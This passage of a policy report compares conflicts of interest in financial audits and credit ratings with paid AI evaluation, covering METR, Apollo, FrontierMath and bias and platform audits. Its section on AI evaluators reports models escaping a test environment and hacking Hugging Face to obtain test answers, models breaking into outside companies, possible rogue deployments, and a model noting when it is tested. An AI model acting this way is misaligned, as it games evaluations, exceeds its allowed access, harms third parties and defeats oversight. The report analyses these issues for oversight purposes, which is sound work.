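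Governments spent the next seven years reducing these plans. The bill promised in the 2024 King's Speech covered only a fraction of what the reviews had proposed, as AB magazine's *Government reneges on audit reform* points out. In January 2026 the minister Blair McDougall abandoned what was left. His *Letter from Minister McDougall to BTC Chair Audit Reform Legislation* (2026) explains that some measures would raise costs for business, audits had improved since Carillion, and Parliament was short of time. He still hopes to give the FRC a proper legal basis at some later date.

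ICAEW (2026), which represents the accountants whom the new authority would have regulated, said it could not hide its disappointment, although it agreed that audits were vastly better. Some of that improvement came without a law, because the FRC persuaded the Big Four to separate their audit practices voluntarily. Progress may now have levelled off. Dean Beale of the Centre for Public Interest Audit saw "consolidation" in the FRC's latest findings (Umesh, 2026, *FRC's latest audit quality review suggests consolidation, says CPIA*). Britain has no assurance that the voluntary arrangements will survive once ministers and firms have forgotten Carillion's collapse.

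### Why four firms are hard to punish

Eight firms dominated accounting until the late 1980s. Mergers reduced them to five, and Andersen's collapse left four. These four now audit about 80 per cent of the American stock market by value. They audited 97 per cent of Britain's 350 largest listed companies when the CMA reported.

A multinational company wants an auditor with staff in every country where it operates, and only a few networks have that reach. Large firms can also spread the cost of training, technology and lawsuits over more clients. Smaller rivals struggle to prove that they are as good. In the 2025 inspections, BDO and Grant Thornton, the next two firms by size, had deficiency rates of 34 and 33 per cent, which could deter a company thinking of leaving the Big Four.

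Independence rules narrow the choice further. Suppose a bank uses Deloitte as its auditor, EY to design its financial systems and PwC to run its internal audit. If it wants a new auditor from the Big Four, only KPMG can start at once, which strengthens KPMG's bargaining position. Stricter regulation also drove out some of the smallest competitors. DeFond and Lennox (2011) counted more than 600 small auditors that left the American market after Sarbanes-Oxley, though those that left were, on average, lower-quality auditors than those that stayed.

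With so few large audit firms left, a regulator can hardly close one, and Andersen's collapse has made regulators unlikely to cause another. In 2005 KPMG admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters, and American prosecutors settled for $456 million and a period of supervision instead of indicting the firm. An indictment might have left only three large auditors for nearly every major company. The settlement was sensible given that risk, but the other firms could conclude from it that the authorities would try hard to keep them in business. In DeAngelo's theory, auditors are deterred from giving a wrongful verdict by what they could lose, and here that loss shrinks from the whole business to a fine.

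### Where accounts differ from AI models

PwC, which sells both audits and AI assurance, told NTIA that policymakers should treat financial reporting as "the gold standard" for AI. Other respondents suggested an AI oversight board modeled on the PCAOB. Financial auditing is a useful comparison for the incentives of AI assurance firms, but less so for what they check.

An auditor examines accounts for a fixed period, usually a year that has already ended, so banks and customers can confirm whether many of the recorded sales happened. An assessor of the hiring model described earlier must judge how it will treat applicants it has not yet seen. If the developer updates the model in March, the results of a January test may no longer apply.

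Accountants also broadly agree on what they are looking for. They argue about how to value an unusual investment, but they agree that a balance sheet should balance. NTIA's respondents pointed out that AI audits can take many forms and answer different questions, so a reader needs to know the terms of the engagement and the method to interpret the conclusion. A PCAOB inspector can compare an audit file with a written standard that every auditor must follow, while an inspector of AI assessments would often have to decide first whether the assessor had asked the right question.

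False accounts also tend to be exposed through a restatement or a bankruptcy, which researchers can count. Even so, their studies of consulting fees reached different conclusions. AI has no equivalent of the restatement, because no developer must publish a correction when a model that passed its assessment turns out to have been unsafe or unfair.

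## What did credit rating show about payment by the rated company?

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The grades run from AAA, the safest, down to D for a debt already in default. Investors call grades of BBB− and above "investment grade" and the rest "junk". Ratings show more about the payment conflict than audits do, because grades can be checked against later defaults and because the agencies changed who paid them.

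### From investor-pays to issuer-pays

John Moody published the first ratings in 1909, in a guide to railroad bonds, and for sixty years agencies earned their money by selling such guides to investors. Moody's began charging issuers, the organisations that sell the bonds, in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) repeats one explanation, that cheap photocopying let subscribers share guides with people who hadn't paid for them. The railroad company Penn Central also went bankrupt in 1970, which frightened lenders and gave issuers a new reason to buy ratings.

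Regulators had meanwhile given ratings legal force. In 1936 American bank regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the rating guides classed as speculative. In 1975 the SEC, the American markets regulator, began using ratings in deciding how much capital brokers must hold, and it accepted ratings only from agencies it recognised. Later rules for pension funds, money market funds and insurers also relied on ratings. An issuer therefore needed a good rating from a recognised agency even if investors doubted the agency's judgement.

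The agencies wrote their own rating criteria. When Congress gave the SEC power to register and inspect the agencies in 2006, it barred the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods for producing them.

### Did the change of payer raise the grades?

For about four years, issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P, and both agencies rated many of the same bonds. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used this overlap to compare the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P began charging issuers, its ratings were lower than Moody's for the same bond. Afterwards, they rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in the bonds cannot explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings too.

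The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category. In a summary of the study, Jiang and colleagues calculate that this lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its grades only for bonds whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade or probably paid it higher fees.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) accepts that the ratings rose but disputes the reason. An issuer that hires an agency may also show it private information, so the higher ratings could have been better informed. In that study, companies with more optimistic issuer-paid ratings went on to earn higher profits, and issuer-paid agencies became better at predicting default than investor-paid ones. Both explanations can be true, since an agency paid by an issuer may both know more about it and want to please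 it. The pattern in who benefited fits the payment conflict well, but private information may also reveal most about weaker companies.

Covitz and Harrison (2004), in *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation*, examined about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and S&P. They compared how far the market had anticipated different downgrades, because if an agency delayed a downgrade to please a client, bond prices would fall well before the rating did. The pattern suggested that the agencies' concern for their reputations outweighed the conflict of interest. The data ended in 2002 and covered ordinary corporate bonds, where a bad rating is relatively easy to notice.

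Payment by investors has not reliably produced stricter ratings either. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared the three large issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. Investors can have their own reasons to want inflated ratings. For example, a fund manager who wants to take hidden risks may prefer them (Money and Banking, *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*). The SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones in 2013 for misstatements in its application for official recognition, and *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) cites the case as a sign of regulators' concern about the investor-paid model too.

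### How a bank built a AAA bond

The worst failures came in structured finance, where a bank designs a security instead of borrowing in its own name. Suppose a bank collects home loans worth $100 million and transfers them to a new company set up to hold them. The company sells bonds in three slices, called tranches: $80 million senior, $15 million middle and $5 million bottom. Losses fall on the bottom tranche first. If the loans lose $12 million, the bottom investors lose everything, the middle investors lose $7 million and the senior investors lose nothing. The senior investors lose money only if losses exceed $20 million.

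The rating agency uses a model to estimate how much the loans would lose in a severe downturn. If its criteria require a AAA tranche to survive that downturn, and the estimated loss is 20 per cent, the bank can sell $80 million of AAA bonds. If the agency accepts an estimate of 15 per cent, the bank can sell $85 million. If AAA bonds pay 5 per cent interest and middle-tranche bonds pay 7 per cent, the lower estimate saves the bank $100,000 a year on this small deal.

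Middle tranches were harder to sell, so banks pooled those from many deals into a new security, a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), and divided it into tranches again. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crisis, CDOs created new demand for the lower-rated tranches. Rating agencies gave most of the resulting bonds AAA ratings as well.

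These ratings depended heavily on the agency's assumption about how likely the underlying bonds were to fail together. Suppose a CDO holds 100 equal bonds, each with a 5 per cent chance of becoming worthless, and its senior investors lose money only if more than 20 fail. The chance of that is less than one in a million if the bonds fail independently, but one in twenty if they all depend on the same housing market and fail together. An agency could greatly change its estimate by changing this one assumption, and it had little historical data to base the assumption on.

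Banks could take advantage of the rating criteria without sitting on a committee. In a draft of their study of CDO ratings, Griffin and Tang (2009) explain that banks had free access to the agencies' software, so they often knew the probable result before asking for a rating. They could change the size of the tranches until the deal passed. If a bank and an agency could not agree on the assumptions, the bank could pay a small cancellation fee and try another agency. The sale usually depended on getting the planned ratings, so a refusal was expensive for both the bank and the agency.

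Designing to published criteria is not wrong in itself. A bank that enlarged the bottom tranche to earn a AAA rating made the senior tranche safer. But when the criteria left out a risk, the bank could keep that risk and still get the rating.

### Going beyond the model

The agencies also departed from their own criteria. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, obtained data on 916 CDOs from one of the three large agencies. They compared the share of each deal that the agency's model would have rated AAA with the share that received the grade. According to the 2009 draft, the agency raised the AAA share above the model's figure in 84 per cent of deals, and its adjustments added an average of 12.1 percentage points across all deals.

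The agency raised the AAA share most for the weakest deals. In the fifth of deals with the smallest AAA share under the model, that share was 42.6 per cent, but the agency allowed 69.4 per cent. In the strongest fifth, the adjustment was almost zero. Griffin and Tang found that experienced managers, insurance or extra collateral could not justify the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments later had worse downgrades.

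The agency had also become lax in applying its default standard. Before April 2007, 91.2 per cent of the AAA-rated CDOs met only its standard for AA, the next category down. After allowing for both problems, Griffin and Tang concluded that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating. The study cannot show what the analysts were thinking, but analysts judging honestly would not normally favour the weakest deals so consistently.

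Internal records make the commercial pressure clearer. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the combined yearly revenue of the three large agencies rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly because of complex securities. The Center for Public Integrity reported that the subcommittee's documents described the agencies as "beholden" to the investment banks, which the agencies called their clients.

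The subcommittee's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, found that Moody's and S&P eventually downgraded the vast majority of their AAA ratings on mortgage securities and CDOs to junk. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or put on watch more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's gave AAA ratings to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006, and 83 per cent of the mortgage securities rated AAA that year were later downgraded.

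Payment was one of several causes. The Senate subcommittee also blamed inaccurate models, too few staff and federal rules that pushed investors towards high grades. *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (2010), by the man who ran S&P's mortgage ratings until 2005, lists the SEC's lack of oversight as the first cause. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2010) stresses that the models were prone to error and that the banks had designed their products to satisfy them. The payment conflict dated from the 1970s, but a few banks had since begun to bring in a great deal of business, for products whose ratings nobody could yet check against experience.

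The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, defends the issuer-pays model partly on the grounds that higher-rated mortgage securities and CDOs still defaulted less often than lower-rated ones. The agencies had ranked the securities roughly correctly. But a bank's capital requirement depended on the grade itself, so if all the grades were too high, the bank could still have too little capital.

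### Competition for the client

Policymakers had long hoped that more competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn used Fitch's growth to test this on corporate bonds. In the median industry, Fitch's share of ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but it rose much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn compared the ratings that Moody's and S&P gave in industries where Fitch had a large share with those they gave where its share was small.

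The study found that ratings rose where Fitch's market share was larger. A typical increase in its share went with a rise of one step, such as from A− to A, for roughly one company in five. Comparing each company with itself over time reduced the effect to about one in nine. Ratings also became worse at predicting default. Companies rated as junk were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years where Fitch had a small share, but only 2.2 times as likely where it had a large share.

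Assessor shopping cannot easily explain this, because Moody's and S&P rated almost every public corporate bond whether or not the issuer paid. Becker and Milbourn think that competition reduced the future profits that had made a good reputation worth protecting. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings once they accounted for unobserved differences between industries. Fitch did not choose its industries at random, so the corporate evidence is suggestive at best.

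For CDOs, the evidence of competitive pressure is more direct. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* compares the assumptions Moody's and S&P made about the same deals and finds that an agency tended to adjust its result upwards when its rival's assumptions were more lenient. Tranches rated AAA by both agencies defaulted more often than those rated AAA by only one, the opposite of what would be expected if rating shopping were the only problem. In October 2007, Raymond McDaniel, then chief executive of Moody's, told his directors that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends", as quoted in Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*.

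Competition from a rating agency paid by investors seems to improve the ratings of an agency paid by issuers. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality…*, found that S&P's ratings of a company became more responsive to the company's real credit risk once Egan-Jones, which investors pay, began to rate it. S&P could not lose the issuer's fee to Egan-Jones, but its ratings could look poor by comparison.

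### What Congress changed

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 let issuers keep paying for ratings but tried to limit the damage in other ways. It created an office at the SEC to inspect every recognised agency each year, and barred sales staff from influencing ratings. Agencies must publish their methods, their main assumptions and the past performance of their ratings. Under an SEC rule that took effect the same year, a bank that hires one agency to rate a structured product must give other recognised agencies the same information, so that they can publish a rival opinion. Few agencies have done so, because nobody pays them for it.

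The Dodd-Frank Act also required federal regulators to replace ratings in their rules with other measures of credit risk. This change was aimed directly at the demand for ratings that the rules had created, but it did not cover private contracts, many of which still require a minimum rating, or state insurance rules.

The change to liability failed within a day. Congress repealed an exemption that had protected agencies from being sued as experts over ratings in the official documents for a bond sale. The agencies then refused to let issuers include their ratings in these documents. SEC rules required ratings in the documents for publicly sold asset-backed bonds, so that market stopped. The day after the president signed the Act, the SEC told Ford's finance company that it would take no action against the company for leaving ratings out, and in November it extended this relief indefinitely.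 A separate provision made it easier to sue an agency that recklessly failed to investigate the facts behind a rating. The largest penalties came from government lawsuits over ratings from before the crisis. S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion in 2015 and Moody's about $864 million in 2017.

Insurance Journal reported in 2011 that critics thought the Act had done little about the payment conflict. In May 2010 the Senate had voted 64 to 35 for a stronger measure, an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have stopped issuers of structured products from choosing the agency that gave the first rating. A board with a majority of investors would have assigned an agency to each product, perhaps by lottery, by rotation or according to past accuracy. The issuer would still have paid for that rating, and could have bought further ratings from any agency.

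Negotiators from the House and Senate replaced the plan with a study, after which the SEC was to set up an assignment system to the extent it judged necessary or appropriate. The SEC's December 2012 report did not recommend the plan and proposed a public discussion instead. The SEC held the discussion in May 2013 but made no rule. Opponents had argued that investors would treat an assigned rating as government-approved, that agencies guaranteed work would have less reason to improve, and that the board would have its own conflicts of interest. Judging agencies by their accuracy would also be slow, because many bonds take years to default. These objections deserve weight, but they are untested because the SEC never tried the plan, even on a small group of securities.

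The industry has changed little since 2008. Three agencies had more than 90 per cent of the American market then, and they still accounted for more than 90 per cent of outstanding ratings in the mid-2020s. In 2026 issuers still usually choose and pay the agency.

The sharpest recent dispute is about loans that private investment firms make and American life insurers buy. Smaller agencies rate many of these loans in unpublished letters, and state rules let an insurer hold less capital against a highly rated loan. In October 2025 researchers at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned that the smaller agencies had commercial reasons to give generous ratings. State rules still rely on private ratings, but since January 2026 the state insurance regulators' association has been able to challenge and overrule a rating that its own analysts think is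 at least three steps too high.

### What carries over to AI

Competition among AI assessors could lower the quality of their verdicts if developers choose between them. The evidence for this from credit rating is stronger for complex products, which AI models resemble. This does not mean that governments should protect a monopoly. Xia's result suggests that an assessor working for insurers or large buyers could make developer-paid assessors more careful, if it had enough access to form its own opinion.

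A law that relies on a private assessment also creates demand for that assessment, whether or not it is accurate. In *The Value of Ratings*, Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024) point out that ratings could move bond markets even if they contained no information, because rules and mandates restrict what many investors may hold. If a certificate shielded a developer from lawsuits or qualified it for government contracts, the developer would want one even if no customer believed it, and would have reason to look for the cheapest assessor the law accepted. Dodd-Frank shows how hard it is to remove legal reliance on private assessments once contracts and other rules have copied it.

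AI assessment differs from credit rating in several ways, most of which put AI assessment at a disadvantage. A corporate rating predicts one well-defined event, default, and agencies have more than a century of past defaults to learn from. An AI assessment may cover bias, security and dangerous capabilities, with no agreed event that would prove it wrong. Bonds also have market prices, which investors can compare with the ratings every day. Moody's and S&P could rate a company from its public accounts without being hired, whereas an AI assessor usually needs the developer's permission to examine anything beyond the released product. The assessor's position is closer to that of an agency rating a CDO, whose issuer could prevent an unwanted rating by withholding information.

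The people who relied on bad ratings were mostly professional investors who had the means to sue, unlike most job applicants. But no AI certificate yet has legal force close to what ratings had in 2007, and downgrading a model would not oblige thousands of institutions to sell it on the same day. A developer can also retrain a model that fails an assessment, whereas a bank could not fix the home loans it had already bought.

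## How independent have AI auditors and evaluators been so far?

Most organisations that assess advanced AI have ties to the companies that build it, such as fees, free use of models, shared donors or staff who used to work there. These ties are well documented, but there is hardly any proof that they have changed a verdict. The lack of proof is only weak reassurance, because outsiders can seldom read or repeat a full assessment.

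### Who funds the evaluators of the most capable models

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, takes no money from AI companies. Foundations, individual donors and the UK's AI Security Institute support it, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR now also refuses donations from employees of the leading developers. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote earlier that it would accept them if the employees were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. She added that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

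Developers still give METR a significant amount of free use of their models, for its general research as well as its evaluations. A developer that disliked a report could stop providing this free use, though METR would keep its donors.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or sabotage their developers, generally asks its clients to pay a market rate. Its statement *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the result and separate grants or investments from companies Apollo evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a developer may not take part in evaluating it.

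These rules do not cover a newer line of business. In January Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. It had raised money from investors to build tools that monitor AI agents, and planned to offer them first to companies "at the frontier of AI agent development or usage". Some of those companies could be developers it evaluates, and Apollo might then lose a software sale as well as its next evaluation contract if it judged them harshly. Apollo has reserved board seats for directors who are allowed to put its mission first, which protects it from pressure by investors more than from pressure by clients.

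Other evaluators are ordinary businesses. Holmes reported in *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all hired Irregular, a start-up that tests whether people could use models for cyberattacks or fraud. Irregular would find it hard to replace any of these clients.

Donors can bring conflicts too. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, gave $600,000 to the research group Epoch AI in 2025 and supplies most of the money for a fund that supports METR. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' joint body, grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and whose donors have spent heavily on AI safety. Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *Inside the scramble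 for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have come under attack for these ties. The likely direction of any bias is unclear. A donor with shares in Anthropic would gain from a favorable assessment of the company, whereas one who fears an AI catastrophe might prefer to fund alarming findings.

Taxpayers fund the government institutes, so developers cannot cut their budgets. But those governments also want developers' cooperation and investment. In 2025 the UK signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to explore using their models in public services, while its AI Security Institute was testing those models with the companies' permission.

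### Time, access and the right to publish

According to Brundage and colleagues, outside evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks with a model and often get only days. The developer may also change the model halfway through the test, and developers often won't promise to keep the test questions out of future training. For its September 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version and could read the model's written reasoning on two of those days.

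Evaluators also tend to be brought in late, after a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught an incident disclosed that July, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the test answers. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, point out that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to reveal them. Apollo sells evaluations and Freedman runs a group that promotes licensed outside verifiers, so both have an interest in the argument, but even an honest evaluator can miss a great deal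 by seeing only the finished model.

Developers have had some control over publication as well. METR previously had to submit certain reports to companies for approval. In February and March 2026, it ran a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and non-public information. The companies had no right to approve the final report, but each could remove its own confidential information from the text or withdraw without the public finding out.

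METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good working relationships with developers influenced both the offer of a silent exit and how hard it resisted redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies.

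This is unusually direct evidence that dependence on access influenced a published assessment. The influence seems to have been marginal, because the main conclusion was unflattering. METR found that the companies' internal AI agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make these deployments hard to shut down. Apollo has also been willing to qualify good news. It found that Google's Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved less than earlier models, but warned that the model had become much more likely to remark that it was being tested, which made the improvement less certain.

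In the autumn of 2026 developers began to offer "embedded" evaluation, in which outsiders work inside the company for months. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was starting to receive employee-like access and would publish the results. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged employee-level access in September, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. Six Apollo staff are to spend four months at OpenAI and write two public reports. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge.

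Embedding evaluators at AI developers could help them catch more problems, because they would see models during training, but it could also make them less independent. They would spend months among the people they are judging, and the developer could end their access to the office.

### People who change sides

Many evaluators used to work at an AI developer. Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. Page Hedley, who now runs Guidelight, one of the organisations that Bak-Coleman criticises, also worked at OpenAI, as did Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung, who later took senior technical posts at the UK's AI Security Institute. Some people also hold positions at more than one assessor. Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of the certifier and insurer AIUC, sits on METR's board and was previously its chief operating officer.

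Evaluators who used to work for a developer know which records to ask for, but they may also own stock in it, have friends on the team under review, or share the team's assumptions about what counts as dangerous. Those who left after a disagreement could instead be biased against the developer.

For the payment conflict, it is more worrying when evaluators move to industry than the reverse, because an evaluator who hopes for a job at an AI company has a personal reason to stay on good terms with it. The temptation may be large. Barnes has described pay at AI companies as "skyrocketing", which makes it harder for METR to recruit. In 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, then associate director of Epoch AI, left with two colleagues to found Mechanize, a company that builds training environments to sell to AI developers. These examples show that people move in both directions, but not how often they do, or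 whether anyone softened a report before leaving.

### FrontierMath and its undisclosed sponsor

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models, in November 2024. The leading models then solved less than 2 per cent of them. In December OpenAI unveiled its o3 model, which scored just over 25 per cent. Epoch did not disclose until then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

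OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, owned them, and could see most of the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this. Fortune (2025) reported that the arrangement became a scandal in January 2025, after an Epoch contractor complained online. Epoch's Besiroglu apologised in the discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, explaining that the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing who paid or who had access to the data. Epoch AI later accepted more of the blame in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, conceding that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an unnamed AI company was the sponsor.

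Besiroglu also said that a set of problems hidden from OpenAI let Epoch verify a model's score independently. But Epoch clarified that the set of 50 problems was still being finalised, so nobody outside OpenAI had used it to check the December score. OpenAI would also own these problems, though it would not see the solutions.

When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got a score of about 10 per cent. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported the gap between this score and OpenAI's own. The gap could be innocent, since OpenAI may have let the model compute for longer, used a different version of it or tested it on a different selection of problems. The most important fact for judging Epoch's independence is that it published a result that embarrassed its sponsor. The episode shows a serious conflict of interest and poor disclosure, but not that Epoch manipulated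 a score. It is also a small example of payment and rule-writing combined, since OpenAI had paid for the test and owned the questions.

Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding before they took part, and to publicly disclose sponsorship and data access. The FrontierMath benchmark's page now states that OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations and larger contracts, including model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI, and a FrontierMath data audit for OpenAI in 2026. Epoch also invests some of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares, according to the page. By the page's figures, the foundation Coefficient Giving has granted Epoch about $48 million since 2022, so Epoch probably depends more on this donor than on any developer.

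Epoch also found errors in 42 per cent of the benchmark's problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. In June 2026 it released a new version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12. By then, people had been using the faulty version to compare models for a year and a half. Epoch keeps nearly all the problems secret so that developers cannot train models on them, but this also keeps outside mathematicians from finding the mistakes.

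### New York's bias audits

New York City has enforced Local Law 144, its law on automated hiring tools, since July 2023. An employer that uses such a tool must have had an independent auditor check it for bias within the past year, and must post a summary of the results. The employer or the tool's vendor may choose and pay the auditor, who must not have helped to develop or use the tool. The summary gives impact ratios, which compare selection rates between groups, but the law sets no minimum ratio that a tool must meet to pass.

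For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for evidence of these audits at 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices employers must give applicants. Nearly all the audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, the level below which American regulators traditionally suspect discrimination.

These tools may have been fair. But an employer largely decides whether its tool falls under the law, so one that gets a bad result could conclude that the law doesn't apply and post nothing. The published audits would then look reassuring even if every auditor had been honest. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or had no duty to post one, a situation the researchers called "null compliance".

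The rules had changed in industry's favour before enforcement began. In a 2024 study, Lara Groves and other researchers interviewed 16 people working under the law and found that lobbying had narrowed the definition of a hiring tool until most companies considered their products exempt. The interviewees also disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The pressure on these rules came mainly from businesses that would have had to commission audits, rather than from the auditors.

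In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. The city's consumer protection department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases among the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the staff judged enforcement "ineffective", partly because the department handled complaints badly.

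The department took no fees from the employers it was checking, and it still missed nearly everything. A lenient verdict can come from too little effort or expertise, so when a paid assessor gives one, the payment isn't necessarily the cause. The Comptroller's review examined whether employers had followed the law, not whether the auditors had calculated the bias figures correctly.

### Europe's audits of large platforms

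The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year at their own expense. The auditors must examine recommendation algorithms, among other things. An auditor may not accept a fee that depends on the result, or sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before or after the audit. It can still sell unrelated services. The platforms published their first reports in late 2024. Meta and Google hired EY, TikTok hired KPMG, and the non-profit that runs Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, a specialist firm.

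The auditors had few settled criteria and had to devise many benchmarks themselves. For example, the Act requires platforms to limit risks to elections and to children by "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, but gives no figure for how much risk may remain. The European Commission's audit rules require a platform to give its auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. These are useful evidence, but an auditor with nothing better might adopt them as its audit criteria. A favourable opinion could then mean that the platform met a target it had largely set for itself, and readers could not safely compare it with an opinion on a rival platform.

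These audits have two advantages over most assessments of AI models. The platforms must publish the reports, with confidential parts removed, and the Commission can investigate the same duties itself. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over misleading "verified" badges, a poor advertising archive and restrictions on researchers' access to data. Outsiders can compare a regulator's findings with an auditor's opinion, although the two may cover different periods and apply different tests.

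### Accountants and consultants enter the market

*Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products* (Kissin, 2025) reported in the Financial Times that by June 2025 Deloitte, EY and PwC were preparing to sell AI assurance, hoping to use the reputations they had earned in financial auditing. Pragasen Morgan, EY's UK head of technology risk, thought none of the Big Four was ready to give complete assurance of an AI model, because models change over time and a firm could face large liabilities if a product it had approved went wrong. His caution fits the theory that assessors with a lot to lose are more careful. It also suggests that the large firms may prefer narrow engagements, such as checking that a chatbot answers accurately, to judging whether a model is safe.

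The same firms earn money when clients adopt AI. In 2024 PwC became the first reseller of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large companies. If PwC assessed a system built on that product, a bad verdict could hurt its own sales. Rules limit what financial auditors may sell to their audit clients, but there is no general equivalent for AI assessments.

Accenture, which began as the consulting arm of Enron's auditor, Andersen, has a more immediate conflict. It is now one of Anthropic's outside evaluators, but the two companies had already announced a partnership in December 2025 to sell Anthropic's models to businesses and train about 30,000 Accenture staff.

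Whether this disqualifies Accenture depends on whose definition of independence applies. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that it could easily meet this test. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, goes further and says that evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with the developer, a condition that the partnership appears to breach. The Forum's members would benefit if developers followed its definition, because it excludes large consultancies that compete with them but still allows fixed fees for evaluations.

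### Failures in neighbouring certification

Data security and privacy certification is older than AI assurance and works in a similar way, because the company being certified pays for it. In March 2026 an anonymous writer, deepdelver (2026), in *Delve*, accused the start-up Delve of faking such certification. Delve sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates, which cover how they protect information. The writer alleged that Delve invented evidence, drafted the auditors' conclusions, and sent customers to audit firms that approved the reports without proper checks.

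Delve disputes this and attributes the similarity between its customers' reports to standard industry templates. According to Inc., Delve had been valued at $300 million, and several customers announced that they were moving to rivals. The allegations are unproved. If they are true, Delve's customers may also face legal risk, since IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates could be liable.

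Delve's business model raises a concern about auditor independence even if the company did nothing wrong. A software company that sends hundreds of customers to the same few auditors becomes their most important source of work. An auditor could withstand losing any one of those customers, but not losing the company's referrals. Sellers of AI governance software could create the same dependence if they also recommended assessors.

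An older and better established case is TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites and promised to recheck each site every year. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission found that it had skipped the check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle. The economist Benjamin Edelman had already found that sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one, which he could discover only because someone else had independently tested the same sites for safety. Dubious sites had more use for a seal, and TRUSTe's checks were too weak to keep them out.

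### Why bias is so hard to detect

AI assessments rarely get a second test of this kind. Epoch's test of o3 is an exception, but it checked a developer's claim, not another assessor's verdict. AI also has few events that could later prove a verdict wrong, as a bond default can for a credit rating.

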